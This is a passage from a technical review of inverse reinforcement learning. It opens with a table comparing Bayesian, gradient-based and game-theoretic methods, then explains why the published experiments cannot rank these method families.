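| Output | A distribution over rewards, or its peak | One reward | A policy or a mixture of policies; AIRL also returns a reward |
| Planner calls | Many for PolicyWalk; none during inference for ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL | One per step for policy matching; partial policy updates for Zeng and colleagues; none for GIRL until someone uses the reward | One per round for MWAL; a single linear program for LPAL; continual policy training for GAIL and AIRL |
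| Model or interaction | A model for exact posteriors; AVRIL can use recordings alone | Usually a model or interaction; GIRL needs only recordings | A model for LPAL and usually for MWAL; interaction for GAIL and AIRL |
| Poor expert | Treats mistakes as noise, with β fixed or inferred | Usually treats mistakes as noise; GIRL assumes the expert is optimal within its policy family | MWAL and LPAL can do better than the expert if the feature signs are right; GAIL copies the expert |
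| Main guarantee | The policy for the mean reward is best on average, if the prior and the expert model are correct | The maximum-entropy loss has no poor local minima for linear rewards | MWAL and LPAL do at least as well as the expert under every admissible reward, up to a bounded error |
| Largest tasks tested | Atari games from screen images | Simulated robots with neural-network rewards | Language models with 7 billion parameters |

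Choi and Kim's 2015 method would change the entry for poor experts only slightly. Like Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's method, it infers β instead of fixing it. It also puts a prior on the parameters of the reward prior, which reduces the effect of a poorly chosen prior. They report that it accurately predicted taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records. This test uses real data, but it can measure only prediction because the drivers' true rewards are unknown.

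### Why the tests cannot rank the families

None of these experiments compares all three families. Choi and Kim's gridworld experiments include Bayesian and gradient methods but not MWAL. Ratia and colleagues, the parsing study and the 2025 comparison include gradient and game-theoretic methods but no posterior over rewards. Bajgar and colleagues include no adversarial method. Combining the results would not give a three-way comparison, because the tasks, baselines and information given to the learner all differ.

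The older tests are also far smaller than current applications. Choi and Kim's largest problem had 3,150 states, and a planner could solve it exactly. For a language model, the equivalent of a planner call is a training run that finds only an approximate answer, so a method that needs many planner calls would need many training runs. Bayesian methods have changed most since then. The 2011 sampling results stopped at 256 weights, whereas QVIRL now learns from screen images.

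Game-theoretic methods have changed too, replacing MWAL's fixed list of features with a trained classifier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this helps in large problems. With enough data, training against a logistic classifier is equivalent to matching many averages between real and simulated behaviour, giving the most informative averages the most weight. The classifier finds those averages itself, so MWAL's poor results with six hand-picked sailing features are little evidence of how well GAIL or RARO perform.

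Real deployments don't settle the question either. Bajgar and colleagues point to route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic, and note that work applying IRL in such settings generally learns a single reward. This shows that single-reward methods can run at that scale, but not how a Bayesian or adversarial method would have performed on the same routes.
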